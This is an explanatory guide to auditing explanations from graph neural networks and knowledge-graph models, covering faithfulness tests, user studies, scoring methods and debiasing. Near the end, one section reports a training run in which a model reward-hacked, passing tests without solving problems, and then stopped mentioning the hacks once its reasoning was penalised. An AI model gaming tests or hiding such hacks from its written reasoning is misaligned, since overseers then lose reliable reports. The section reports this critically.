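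Trivial explanations work well for some tasks. If the answer depends only on whether a pattern is present, such as a ring of atoms in a molecule, they are the same as prime implicant explanations, the formal alternative. Prime implicant explanations are also hard to compute and can be very large, so they are not a practical replacement everywhere.

### An explanation that works as a code

An explanation can also fail more seriously, by having nothing to do with the reason for the answer. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes, where the task is to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant.

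The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then select the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "yes" and green means "no". The network is always right, but its explanations never include a red or blue node.

In a self-explaining network, the part that selects evidence and the part that decides are both trained to get the answer right. R2D2 also has these two parts, but its agents receive no reward for accuracy, so training does not encourage them to develop such a code.

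Azzolin and colleagues used this failure to test measures of faithfulness. They trained networks to output irrelevant explanations, all of which a good measure should reject. On the coloured graphs, a test that deleted random links rejected at most 11%, because the answer depends on the number of nodes, not their links. A test that deleted everything except the explanation rejected 12% to 32%. This second test misses the green code because a graph with only a green node has no red or blue nodes, and the extractor selects green in a tie.

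Their own measure keeps the explanation, adds back many different parts of the original graph, and rejects the explanation if any of these additions changes the prediction. For example, adding only blue nodes to the green one would expose the code. With 50 attempts per explanation, it rejected about half of the false explanations on the coloured graphs and at least 94% on images of digits and on molecules. It can also reject good explanations, because a partial graph may be unusual enough to change the prediction by itself. And it accepts an explanation that consists of the whole graph, which one network produced.

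Such codes also arose in ordinary training. One network reached 98.9% accuracy on the coloured graphs while highlighting the green and violet nodes. Others highlighted the background of digit images or the punctuation in sentences. Another design picked out the digits themselves, so the failure isn't inevitable.

### Explanations that change when the model runs again

In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that self-explaining networks gave different explanations when trained from different random starting points. They attribute these differences to weak pressure to keep explanations short, which lets them include redundant links.

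Even without retraining, a network that is given its own explanation in place of the full graph may select different links for the new explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the network's scoring, in which a link's score depends partly on the links around it, and the explanation changes how much weight those have. The researchers suggest that training gives some links a stable high or low score, while the scores of others depend mostly on the surrounding links.

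Links that really mattered to the task usually kept their scores. More pressure for short explanations can help up to a point, but in one experiment too much pressure made even the important links unstable, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

As a remedy, the researchers run the network twice and reduce the score of any link that changed:

new score = first score × (1 − η × change between runs)

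Here η sets the strength of the correction, and negative results count as zero. With η = 1, a link that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a new score of 0.45, while a link that stays at 0.8 keeps its score and now ranks above the first.

*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2026) goes further and uses consistency as a training goal to make explanations more faithful. However, a consistent explanation can still be false. In the coloured graphs, the extractor selects the green node again when it receives only that node.

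### From crude plants to natural correlations

A method that finds a planted shortcut may still miss a natural one. Hospital tags are easy to see, and adding ten links at once greatly changes a paper's neighbourhood. Natural correlations can be much weaker, such as footballers' slight preference for clubs from their birthplace. They may also be mixed with legitimate evidence. For example, a friendship can reflect both a shared profession and shared fame, so it is less clear what a correct explanation should cite than it is with a hospital tag, which is clearly separate from the bones in an X-ray.

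A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If a method misses ten planted correlations that changed the model's answer, an auditor has little reason to trust it when it finds nothing wrong on real data.

An auditor can make the test harder by weakening the planted correlation. In the example of the invented friend of 200 actors, adding 50 friends with other professions reduces the share who are actors to 80%, and adding 200 instead reduces it to 50%. The auditor should confirm each time that the model still uses the friendship, and note when the explanations stop citing it.

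The test should also use the same type of model as the one under audit, and similar data. In the CiteSeer test, SmoothGrad found an average of 0.2 of the ten decoys with GCN, but 6.4 with another type of graph neural network.

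## Step five: test whether the explanation helps a reader

An explanation can pass all the earlier tests and still be useless to the reader, like the three film titles given to explain Billy Halop's role in *Hell's Kitchen*. To find out whether it helps, an auditor has to give readers a task with a right answer and check whether they do better with the explanation than without it.

Readers can be asked to predict the model's output or to judge whether it is correct. An explanation like the one that cited Slavia Prague for a player's birthplace may help readers predict the output but make them worse at judging whether it is correct.

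### What to compare

The test needs three groups of readers:

1. One group works without an explanation.
2. Another group gets the real explanation.
3. A control group gets an irrelevant explanation of the same length and style, such as one written for a different case.

The control group is necessary because any extra text can change people's answers, for example by making them read more slowly or accept more outputs. Suppose readers judge 60% of the outputs correctly without an explanation, 72% with the real one and 70% with an irrelevant one. The content of the explanation then accounts for only 2 points of the 12-point improvement.

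If readers judge correctness, about half of the outputs should be wrong. If most are right, a reader who accepts everything will score well, and any explanation that makes people more trusting will seem to help. Reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 350 answers per group, and more if the same people answer many questions.

Ratings of clarity or trust are easier to collect but can't replace this test, since people may trust false explanations as much as others.

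### The R2D2 quiz

Hildebrandt and colleagues tested R2D2's arguments in an online quiz with 44 participants. The quiz had ten statements, five of them true, about celebrities whose names the researchers had hidden, such as "Person 4 has nationality Austrian". For each statement, participants read six of the agents' arguments, in random order and without labels for the two sides, and decided whether the statement was true.

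They were right 81.8% of the time, and the majority was right about nine of the ten statements. They were right 89% of the time when they felt certain and 68.4% of the time when they didn't, which implies that they felt certain about roughly 65% of their answers.

The quiz had right answers, which makes it a better test than asking for ratings. But neither the paper nor its supplement reports a group that saw no arguments, so we have to estimate that group's score. Four of the false statements make the unusual claim that a celebrity is an engineer, a Calvinist, an Armenian or a citizen of the Austrian Empire. Someone who rejected every unusual claim would get these right but miss three true statements, about Jewish ethnicity, Austrian nationality and Methodism. Guessing on the other three would bring the expected score to 5.5 out of ten. By this estimate, the arguments helped a good deal.

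However, the answer was nearly explicit in many of the arguments. Those about whether Person 1 is female included a nomination for the Oscar for best actress, and those about whether Person 9 is female included an award for the best male country singer. Almost any list of facts about these people might contain such hints, so a good control would be to show participants six random paths that start from the same person. If participants did just as well with those, the agents' choice of arguments would have added nothing.

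The quiz also can't show whether any single argument helped, because participants saw all six at once. Two of the arguments about whether Person 8 is Armenian cite a friendship with Michael Jackson. They leave out as much as the Campbell argument does, but participants could ignore them. To test the Campbell argument, one would have to show it alone. Hiding the names also did not fully prevent participants from using their own knowledge, since a film fan knows who directed *From Here to Eternity*.

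Ten statements are too few for a precise result, however many people judge them. A score of nine out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to nearly 100%.

Hildebrandt and colleagues also note that the majority agreed with R2D2's judge on all ten statements, and conclude that the judge is aligned with human intuition. But the majority and the judge each got nine statements right, so they had to agree on at least eight. If each had made its one mistake at random, both mistakes would have fallen on the same statement one time in ten.

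The participants and the judge both wrongly rejected the claim that Margaret Thatcher was a Methodist. Thatcher belonged to two churches during her life, and one of the arguments was that she belonged to the Church of England. The participants probably inferred from this that she wasn't a Methodist, although the instructions had warned them that people can have several religions. The judge may also have learned from the data that belonging to one religion rules out another. If so, it was wrong in this case because it matched human intuition.

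### Kelpie's user study

Rossi and colleagues tested Kelpie's explanations on 44 people aged 23 to 79, most of whom did not work in computer science. The study used 36 correct predictions by ComplEx and TransE on the football-heavy YAGO3-10 dataset. For each prediction, the researchers asked participants how clear the idea of a necessary or sufficient explanation was, what effect removing or adding the cited facts would have, and how reliable the model seemed.

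Participants rated clarity at 8.6 out of 10 on average, and 84.9% of their answers about removing or adding facts were correct. The rest were "nothing would change" (5.4%), "I don't know" (6.6%), and a nonsensical option (3.0%).

This shows that people understood the definitions, but not that they learned anything from the explanations. By definition, removing the facts in a necessary explanation changes the prediction. Someone who knows this can answer correctly without reading the facts, and would do just as well if the researchers replaced them with facts about someone else.

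The answers counted as correct in the user study may not have been true. In the transfer test from step two, TransE's sufficient explanations produced the expected answer in only 4.8% of cases on YAGO3-10. Rossi and colleagues don't report whether they checked the study's 36 explanations this way. If they didn't, "nothing would change" may often have been the right answer for TransE.

On the last question, participants rated ComplEx's reliability at 7.08 out of 10 and TransE's at 5.61. Rossi and colleagues infer that ComplEx relies more on patterns that match human intuition, and suggest that such patterns may be key to accurate predictions. The first inference is reasonable, but it means the trust ratings measured plausibility. Participants saw only correct predictions, so they could judge the models only by how sensible the reasons seemed.

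The ratings do put the two models in the right order. ComplEx ranks the correct answer first for 49.9% of the test facts in this dataset, and TransE for 6.6%. But people gave TransE a score in the middle of the scale even though its first answer is wrong 93% of the time. Comparing only two models also can't show that human-like patterns make predictions accurate.

A better question would be what the model will answer for another player at the same club, or which of several predictions are wrong.

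### Graphs that helped a model but not its readers

Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, compared what helps a model with what people find helpful. Their models answer everyday multiple-choice questions, such as what to put in a teakettle, using a small graph of facts about each answer. The researchers counted a graph as useful if it raised the model's probability for a right answer or lowered it for a wrong one, compared with a model without a graph.

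One study took 23 useful graphs and 23 others, and picked three random paths from each. Ten people rated how well each path supported the model's answer, from 0 ("definitely not useful") to 2 ("definitely useful"). The average rating was 0.929 for the useful graphs and 0.935 for the others.

People may be unable to recognise what helps a model, but the result could have other causes. A graph can contain hundreds of paths, so the three that people saw may not have been the ones that mattered. A change in probability of about one percentage point was enough for a graph to count as useful. If a graph was useful because it made a wrong answer less likely, its paths may not support the model's chosen answer.

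A second study avoided some of these problems by having people rate single paths. The path with the most influence on the model scored 1.09 on average, the one with median influence 1.22 and the one with the least 1.06. Ratings were about 1.27 when the model's answer was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to be right when they use more useful knowledge. But the raters knew the right answer, so they may just have found it harder to see support for a wrong one.

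The raters also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.21 for graphs and 0.13 for single paths. This may be partly because the paths were hard to understand. The paths printed in the paper replace the middle entity with "x", as in "a teakettle is a kind of x, and water is found at x". If the raters saw them in this form, they were missing a fact, like the readers of the Campbell argument. But here the model didn't use the missing entity either.

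### How much does a written reason add?

A written reason can help readers predict a model's answer just by stating that answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) try to correct for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. Explanations written by people usually leak. About 85% did in a dataset of commonsense questions, and about 97% did in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

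For each case, the gain is

gain = (1 if the observer is right with the explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if right without it, otherwise 0)

The adjusted score averages the gain separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain with leaks + average gain without leaks)

An explanation can have a negative gain. One question in the study was about when people buy more products, and the answer was "economic boom". The explanation, "being able to use", led the observer to choose a different option, so the gain was −1.

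Suppose 80 of 100 explanations only restate the answer, and the other 20 are slightly confusing. Without explanations, the observer is right half the time in both groups. With them, it is right 100% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second. The plain average gain is 0.39, but LAS is ½ × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.225. The adjustment removes much, but not all, of the credit for restating the answer, so these explanations still get a positive score although they contain nothing else of use.

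*REV* (2022) instead measures how much new information a reason adds to a vacuous one, which only combines the question and the answer into a sentence. With an evaluator, usually a language model, that estimates the probability of the answer, one can write the score for a single reason as

score = log₂ P(answer, given the vacuous sentence and the reason) − log₂ P(answer, given the vacuous sentence)

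The unit is bits, and one bit means that the probability has doubled.

Suppose the prediction is that Nadia is a nurse. The evaluator gives "nurse" a probability of 0.10 from the question alone and 0.80 from the vacuous sentence "Nadia's job is nurse". The second probability is below 1 because evaluators are imperfect. The table compares two reasons, using invented probabilities.

| Reason | Probability with the question | Gain over the question alone | Probability with the vacuous sentence | Gain over the vacuous sentence |
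|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nursing is Nadia's job." | 0.80 | 3 bits | 0.80 | 0 bits |
| "Nadia gives patients their medicine on a hospital ward." | 0.80 | 3 bits | 0.96 | 0.26 bits |

Both reasons make the answer eight times as likely as it is given the question alone, so they tie on that baseline. Only the second adds anything when the baseline is the vacuous sentence. Its score is small because the vacuous sentence already makes the answer likely, so even a perfect reason would score only 0.32 bits.

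*RORA* (2024) criticises this method because people read the question before they judge a reason, while the evaluator in *REV* starts from the vacuous sentence. A "reason" that only repeats the question can therefore earn credit for information that any reader already has. In a *RORA* experiment, such a reason scored a very high 0.436. *RORA* avoids this by giving the evaluator the question from the start. But with the question alone as the baseline, "Nursing is Nadia's job" would score 3 bits, as the table shows, so the evaluator also has to disregard wording that gives the answer away.

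None of these scores depends on whether the reason is true. The second reason would still get 0.26 bits even if Nadia never worked on a ward and the model used her sex instead.

### Explaining who trusts whom

*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with and without explanations. The study used a graph of an online community that records how much some members trust others. Twenty volunteers had to infer how much one member trusts another from the rest of the graph. Each volunteer answered 12 questions twice, once without help and once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers hid the model's final answer so that the volunteers had to read the reasoning.

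With explanations, accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. The rise in accuracy must be relative, because 240 answers per condition can't produce a difference of exactly 28.97 percentage points. For example, if people got half the answers right without explanations, they got about 64% right with them.

This is good evidence that the reasoning helped people who were new to the task, but it doesn't show why. Practice may account for part of the gain if the version with the explanation often came second. The last step of the reasoning may also have revealed the answer, even with the final line hidden. An irrelevant explanation, such as correct reasoning about two other members, would have been a useful control.

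The average could also hide harm. In a larger test on the same community, the three models that wrote the explanations were right about 67% of the time, so some of the reasoning in the user study probably led to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues don't report how people did in those cases or whether their confidence also rose.

### Explaining film recommendations

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) relied on ratings, and its results show how unreliable ratings can be. The system in the study recommends films by following paths through a knowledge graph. For example, it recommends *Dark Water* to a user who watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas. A language model then turns each recommendation into a short explanation.

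In one version, the language model received the path that had produced the recommendation. In another, it received only the film's title and instructions to write for a layperson and make the system more transparent. This second prompt contained nothing about the user or the path, so the model made up details about which films the user had seen or which genres the user liked.

The researchers asked 216 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including whether they made the system more transparent and whether they would help someone notice wrong recommendations. Of the five versions tested, the one with made-up preferences got the highest average (3.63) and the one based on the true path got the lowest (3.12).

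Length may explain part of the gap. The true explanations were the shortest, at about 28 words on average, and people rated longer texts higher. The participants were also judging recommendations meant for someone else, so they had little chance of noticing a false claim about what "you" like. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer false explanations. But a designer who chose by ratings would have picked the made-up explanations over the true ones, even though the made-up ones had no connection to how the system chose the films. In that respect, they were much like the irrelevant explanations a control group should get.

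### Language models in place of human readers

Wardatzky and colleagues also had 14 language models rate the explanations. On average, the models rated the true path lowest, as people did, but gave it an even lower score of 2.61. They ranked the made-up version second, just behind one based on the user's viewing history. So they were no better than people at noticing explanations that could not be factual.

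Agreement on individual ratings was weaker. Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to the human ratings, scoring 0.446 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.67. However, people hardly agreed with one another either (0.04 to 0.11), so no model could have matched them all. The models also seemed to interpret one question differently, which was whether an explanation would help people notice wrong recommendations. People who liked an explanation usually thought it would, while the models' answers were only weakly related to their other ratings.

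Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using models with at least 120 billion parameters to choose which explanations to test on people, and checking the facts separately. This advice is sensible when there are dozens of possible formats and only enough money to test a few.

A language model reading an explanation like the Campbell argument can also fill in the missing premise from memory, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the argument is clear. Invented names would prevent this, but the test would then leave out what real readers know about Mandela and Campbell. The auditor therefore needs human readers to find out how people understand the argument.

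## What to do when an explanation fails

The remedy depends on which test the explanation failed. If readers lack a fact they need to follow the explanation, the system can show it to them. If the pattern holds only in the dataset, the developers have to change the data or the model, because clearer wording won't make the prediction more reliable. If the model didn't use the cited facts, the developers have to discard the explanation. The wrong remedy can do harm, since adding a missing premise to a reason the model never used makes a false account more convincing.

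### Show the missing facts

The Mandela argument leaves out Campbell's profession, how often friends in the data share a profession, and how common actors are. Hildebrandt and colleagues give neither rate, so the percentages below are the invented ones from step one, for a dataset in which everyone has ten friends. The argument could read:

"Mandela has ten friends in this database, and one of them, Naomi Campbell, is an actor. Of the people with at least one actor among their ten friends, 27% are actors, compared with 20% of everyone."

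Readers can follow this explanation without knowing who Campbell is, and they can see that it is weak. The friendship raises the probability by seven percentage points, and the guess "actor" would still be wrong almost three times in four.

This version leaves out DiCaprio, because a reader who knows Campbell's profession doesn't need him. But the developers should drop that step only if the judge's score stays about the same without it. Otherwise the shorter argument hides something that affected the verdict.

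The base rate has to come from the model's training data, because it varies a lot between datasets. *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* (Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer, 2021) reports 211 actors among about 5,600 people, or 3.8%, in Wikidata12k, a small extract of Wikidata. If actors were that rare in the invented dataset and the friendship rates stayed the same, having an actor among ten friends would raise the probability only to about 5.5%. When an argument is this weak with the correct base rate, the system might as well report that it found no good evidence.

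### Add facts to the dataset

Radstok and colleagues blame biased predictions on the data rather than the models, so they tried to fix the data. From the full Wikidata, they added women who had one of the five most common occupations in Wikidata12k. They preferred women whose facts used relations and values already in the dataset, so that the new entries would be well connected. The number of women rose from 717 to 3,610.

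They then trained two embedding models, TransE and DistMult, and used each to predict the 100 people most likely to have each occupation. The table gives the percentage of women in each group of 100.

| Occupation | Original data | TransE, original | Extended data | TransE, extended | DistMult, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13 | 20 | 34 | 47 | 49 |
| Writer | 25 | 25 | 35 | 75 | 61 |
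| Actor | 57 | 62 | 57 | 67 | 63 |
| Footballer | 1 | 2 | 50 | 92 | 50 |
| Physicist | 2 | 2 | 27 | 44 | 58 |

Adding facts clearly changed what the models learned, but it overcorrected, most of all for footballers, where TransE's list was 92% women although the data were evenly split. DistMult's list, from the same data, was 50% women. So the result also depends on the model, which is a problem for the paper's argument that the data are to blame.

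Under Radstok and colleagues' own definition, a share of women consistently above the share in the data is also a bias, in this case against men. Yet they take the surplus of women as a sign that the model is "less biased than the data".

It is unclear whether balancing made the model less accurate. The researchers conclude that it improved the predictions overall, but they counted only men and women and didn't report how many predictions were right. They concede that the wider gaps between data and predictions could mean the model had become less accurate, although they think random variation is more likely.

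They had first tried SMOTE, an easier method that creates artificial examples by interpolating between existing ones, but it did not balance the predictions. They suspect that the artificial women landed among the embeddings of existing women, which made the parts of the embedding space that were already female more so. Adding real facts about different women avoids this problem.

For the Mandela argument, the developers could add politicians and their friends to the dataset. In step one's dataset with one friend per person, 120 of the 200 people with an actor friend were actors. Adding 300 politicians who have an actor friend but don't act would lower that rate from 60% to 24% (120 of 500). But choosing politicians because they fit that description would create a new correlation. It would be better to add every politician whose friends are recorded in some source, and accept whatever rate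 results.

### Filter the embeddings

Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, found that deleting the offending facts isn't enough. They worked with DBpedia facts about people in the United States. Even after they removed the facts about gender, the embeddings still captured gender, presumably through other facts that correlate with it.

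They therefore trained a filter that changes each person's embedding, and a discriminator that tries to guess the person's gender from the result. Both train on the same quantity:

L = λ × average of ‖F(h) − h‖² + average of [y log D(F(h)) + (1 − y) log(1 − D(F(h)))]

Here h is the original embedding, F(h) is the filtered one, y is the person's recorded gender (coded as 0 or 1), and D is the discriminator's probability that y is 1. The first part grows as the filter changes the embedding more, and the second grows as the discriminator predicts y better. Training adjusts the filter to reduce L and the discriminator to increase it. A larger λ puts more weight on preserving the original embedding.

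Before filtering, a classifier predicted gender correctly 67% to 68% of the time. Afterwards, new classifiers were right 44% to 54% of the time, which is about chance. Accuracy at predicting occupation was 49% before filtering. It stayed at 48% to 49% with TransH but fell to between 41% and 44% with TransD. The paper describes occupation prediction as unharmed, which is true only of TransH.

A filter of this kind removes only bias that its discriminator can detect. Radstok and colleagues object that a more powerful model might still detect the bias.

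The same weakness is easier to see in a simpler method from 2020 that Kraft and Usbeck describe. It finds the direction in the embeddings that separates men from women, and subtracts each occupation's component along that direction:

e′ = e − λ(e · g)g

In this formula, e is the occupation's embedding, g is the gender direction (scaled to length 1), and λ sets how much of e's component along g to remove. The method effectively removed the correlation between gender and occupation, according to a measure based on that same component. When λ = 1, this measure is always zero, whatever else the embedding contains.

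Suppose another number in the embeddings reflects whether someone went to a girls' school. The subtraction doesn't change that number, so the model can still give "nurse" a higher score for people who went to such schools. The bias has then returned through a correlated feature, even though the measure is still zero.

An auditor should check a filtered model with a different measure from the one used to build the filter, preferably on more than one dataset. *Diversity matters* (2023) reports that the ranking of biased occupations can change sharply with the dataset and the embedding method. A profession whose bias appears fixed in one setup may be among the most biased in another.

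Sometimes it is better to stop making the prediction. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that knowledge graphs may be good sources of historical facts but "do not qualify for inference regarding various human attributes". That seems too strict for a film website, but it is sensible advice for a bank, and following it takes less work than building any filter.

### Withdraw a reason that the model didn't use

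If removing the cited facts doesn't change the prediction, the auditor should look for redundant facts and remove those too, as in the Penarth example. If the prediction still doesn't change, the system should stop showing the explanation.

The prediction can stay if it is accurate enough. For a film budget, the system could replace the line about the American director with the less impressive but real basis for its answer: "96% of the film budgets in this dataset are in US dollars".

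The one exception is an argument that is worth reading whether or not the model followed it, like the multiplication that shows a student why 5! is 120. The student can check every step without knowing anything about the model. A system can keep such an argument if it presents it as support for the answer and doesn't claim that the model reached the answer that way. The Campbell argument doesn't qualify, because a reader can't check the rate at which friends share a profession.

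### Let users correct the arguments

Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that users of R2D2 could add a missing fact or exclude a problematic argument from the decision, though they tested neither option. In their example of adding a fact, the system rejects the claim that Barack Obama's nationality is American. The user sees that one agent argued that Obama was born in Kenya, a false claim probably taken from an unreliable website. The user enters the correct birthplace, Hawaii, and the system then accepts that he is American.

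Adding a fact is a good remedy when the record is wrong or incomplete. But R2D2's judge adds up all the arguments, so the path through Kenya would still count unless the user also removed it.

Errors can also return if their source stays in place. Radstok and colleagues report that in 2018 Google wrongly returned Omar Khadr, a former Guantanamo Bay detainee, for the search "Canadian Soldiers". They attribute the error to a Wikidata user's script that copied data from Wikipedia. The error reappeared twice over several months after the first correction, until Google fixed its knowledge graph by hand.

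A more basic limit of excluding an argument is that the supporting agent can replace it with a similar one. Suppose for simplicity that the judge adds up a number for each path. The total for "Mandela was an actor" is 1, which gives a score of σ(1) = 0.73, and the path through Campbell contributes 2. Excluding that path lowers the total to −1 and the score to 0.27. If the supporting agent then runs again and finds a path through another celebrity friend that contributes 1.8, the total rises to 0.8 and the score to 0.69, close to the original 0.73.

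The exclusion removed one path but did not change the judge. In R2D2, the agents and the judge have separate embeddings, so even a new supporting agent would face the same judge. Campbell's embedding can still raise the score for "actor" whenever a path passes through Campbell, even when the question is about someone else. To remove the correlation, the developers have to change the training data, retrain the judge, and check that it hasn't learned the same correlation from other facts, such as who attended the same award ceremonies.

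Exclusion suits arguments that are bad only in the case at hand, for example because they rely on a friendship that never existed. But users can also exclude any argument that contradicts their opinion, so the system should log every exclusion with the score before and after it. If many users exclude the same kind of argument, the developers have good reason to test its premise against the data.

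### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training a model to stop giving bad reasons is riskier still. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Open discussion of the hacks fell by 61%, and the share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

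Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. If hacks grew at that rate, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

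In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same could happen to a hiring model whose developers penalise it for citing fluent Spanish. It might still favour Spanish speakers but stop mentioning the language, which would turn a visible preference into an unverbalized bias. The developers should change the training examples or the grading so that the preference is no longer rewarded, without rewarding or penalising the written reasons. They should then repeat the test with paired résumés to check whether this worked.

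### The audit record

Every remedy that changes the data or the model requires a new audit, so the auditor should record what the last one found. The record should name the exact model version, because retraining can change the removal result, and mark any test that nobody ran as "not tested". Here is an example for the Mandela argument, with all figures invented.

| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Mandela was an actor, because he was a friend of Naomi Campbell |
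| Premise | People with at least one actor among their ten friends are more likely to be actors |
| Rate inside the data | 27%, against a base rate of 20% |
| Rate outside the data | 3% among politicians in another source, against a base rate of 2% |
| Removal result | Without the friendship, the score falls from 0.71 to 0.45 and the verdict changes (threshold 0.5) |
| Reader result | 61% of judgements correct with the argument, 60% with an irrelevant one (350 answers each) |
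| Decision | Stop predicting politicians' professions; add politicians and their recorded friends to the data; retrain the judge and repeat the audit |
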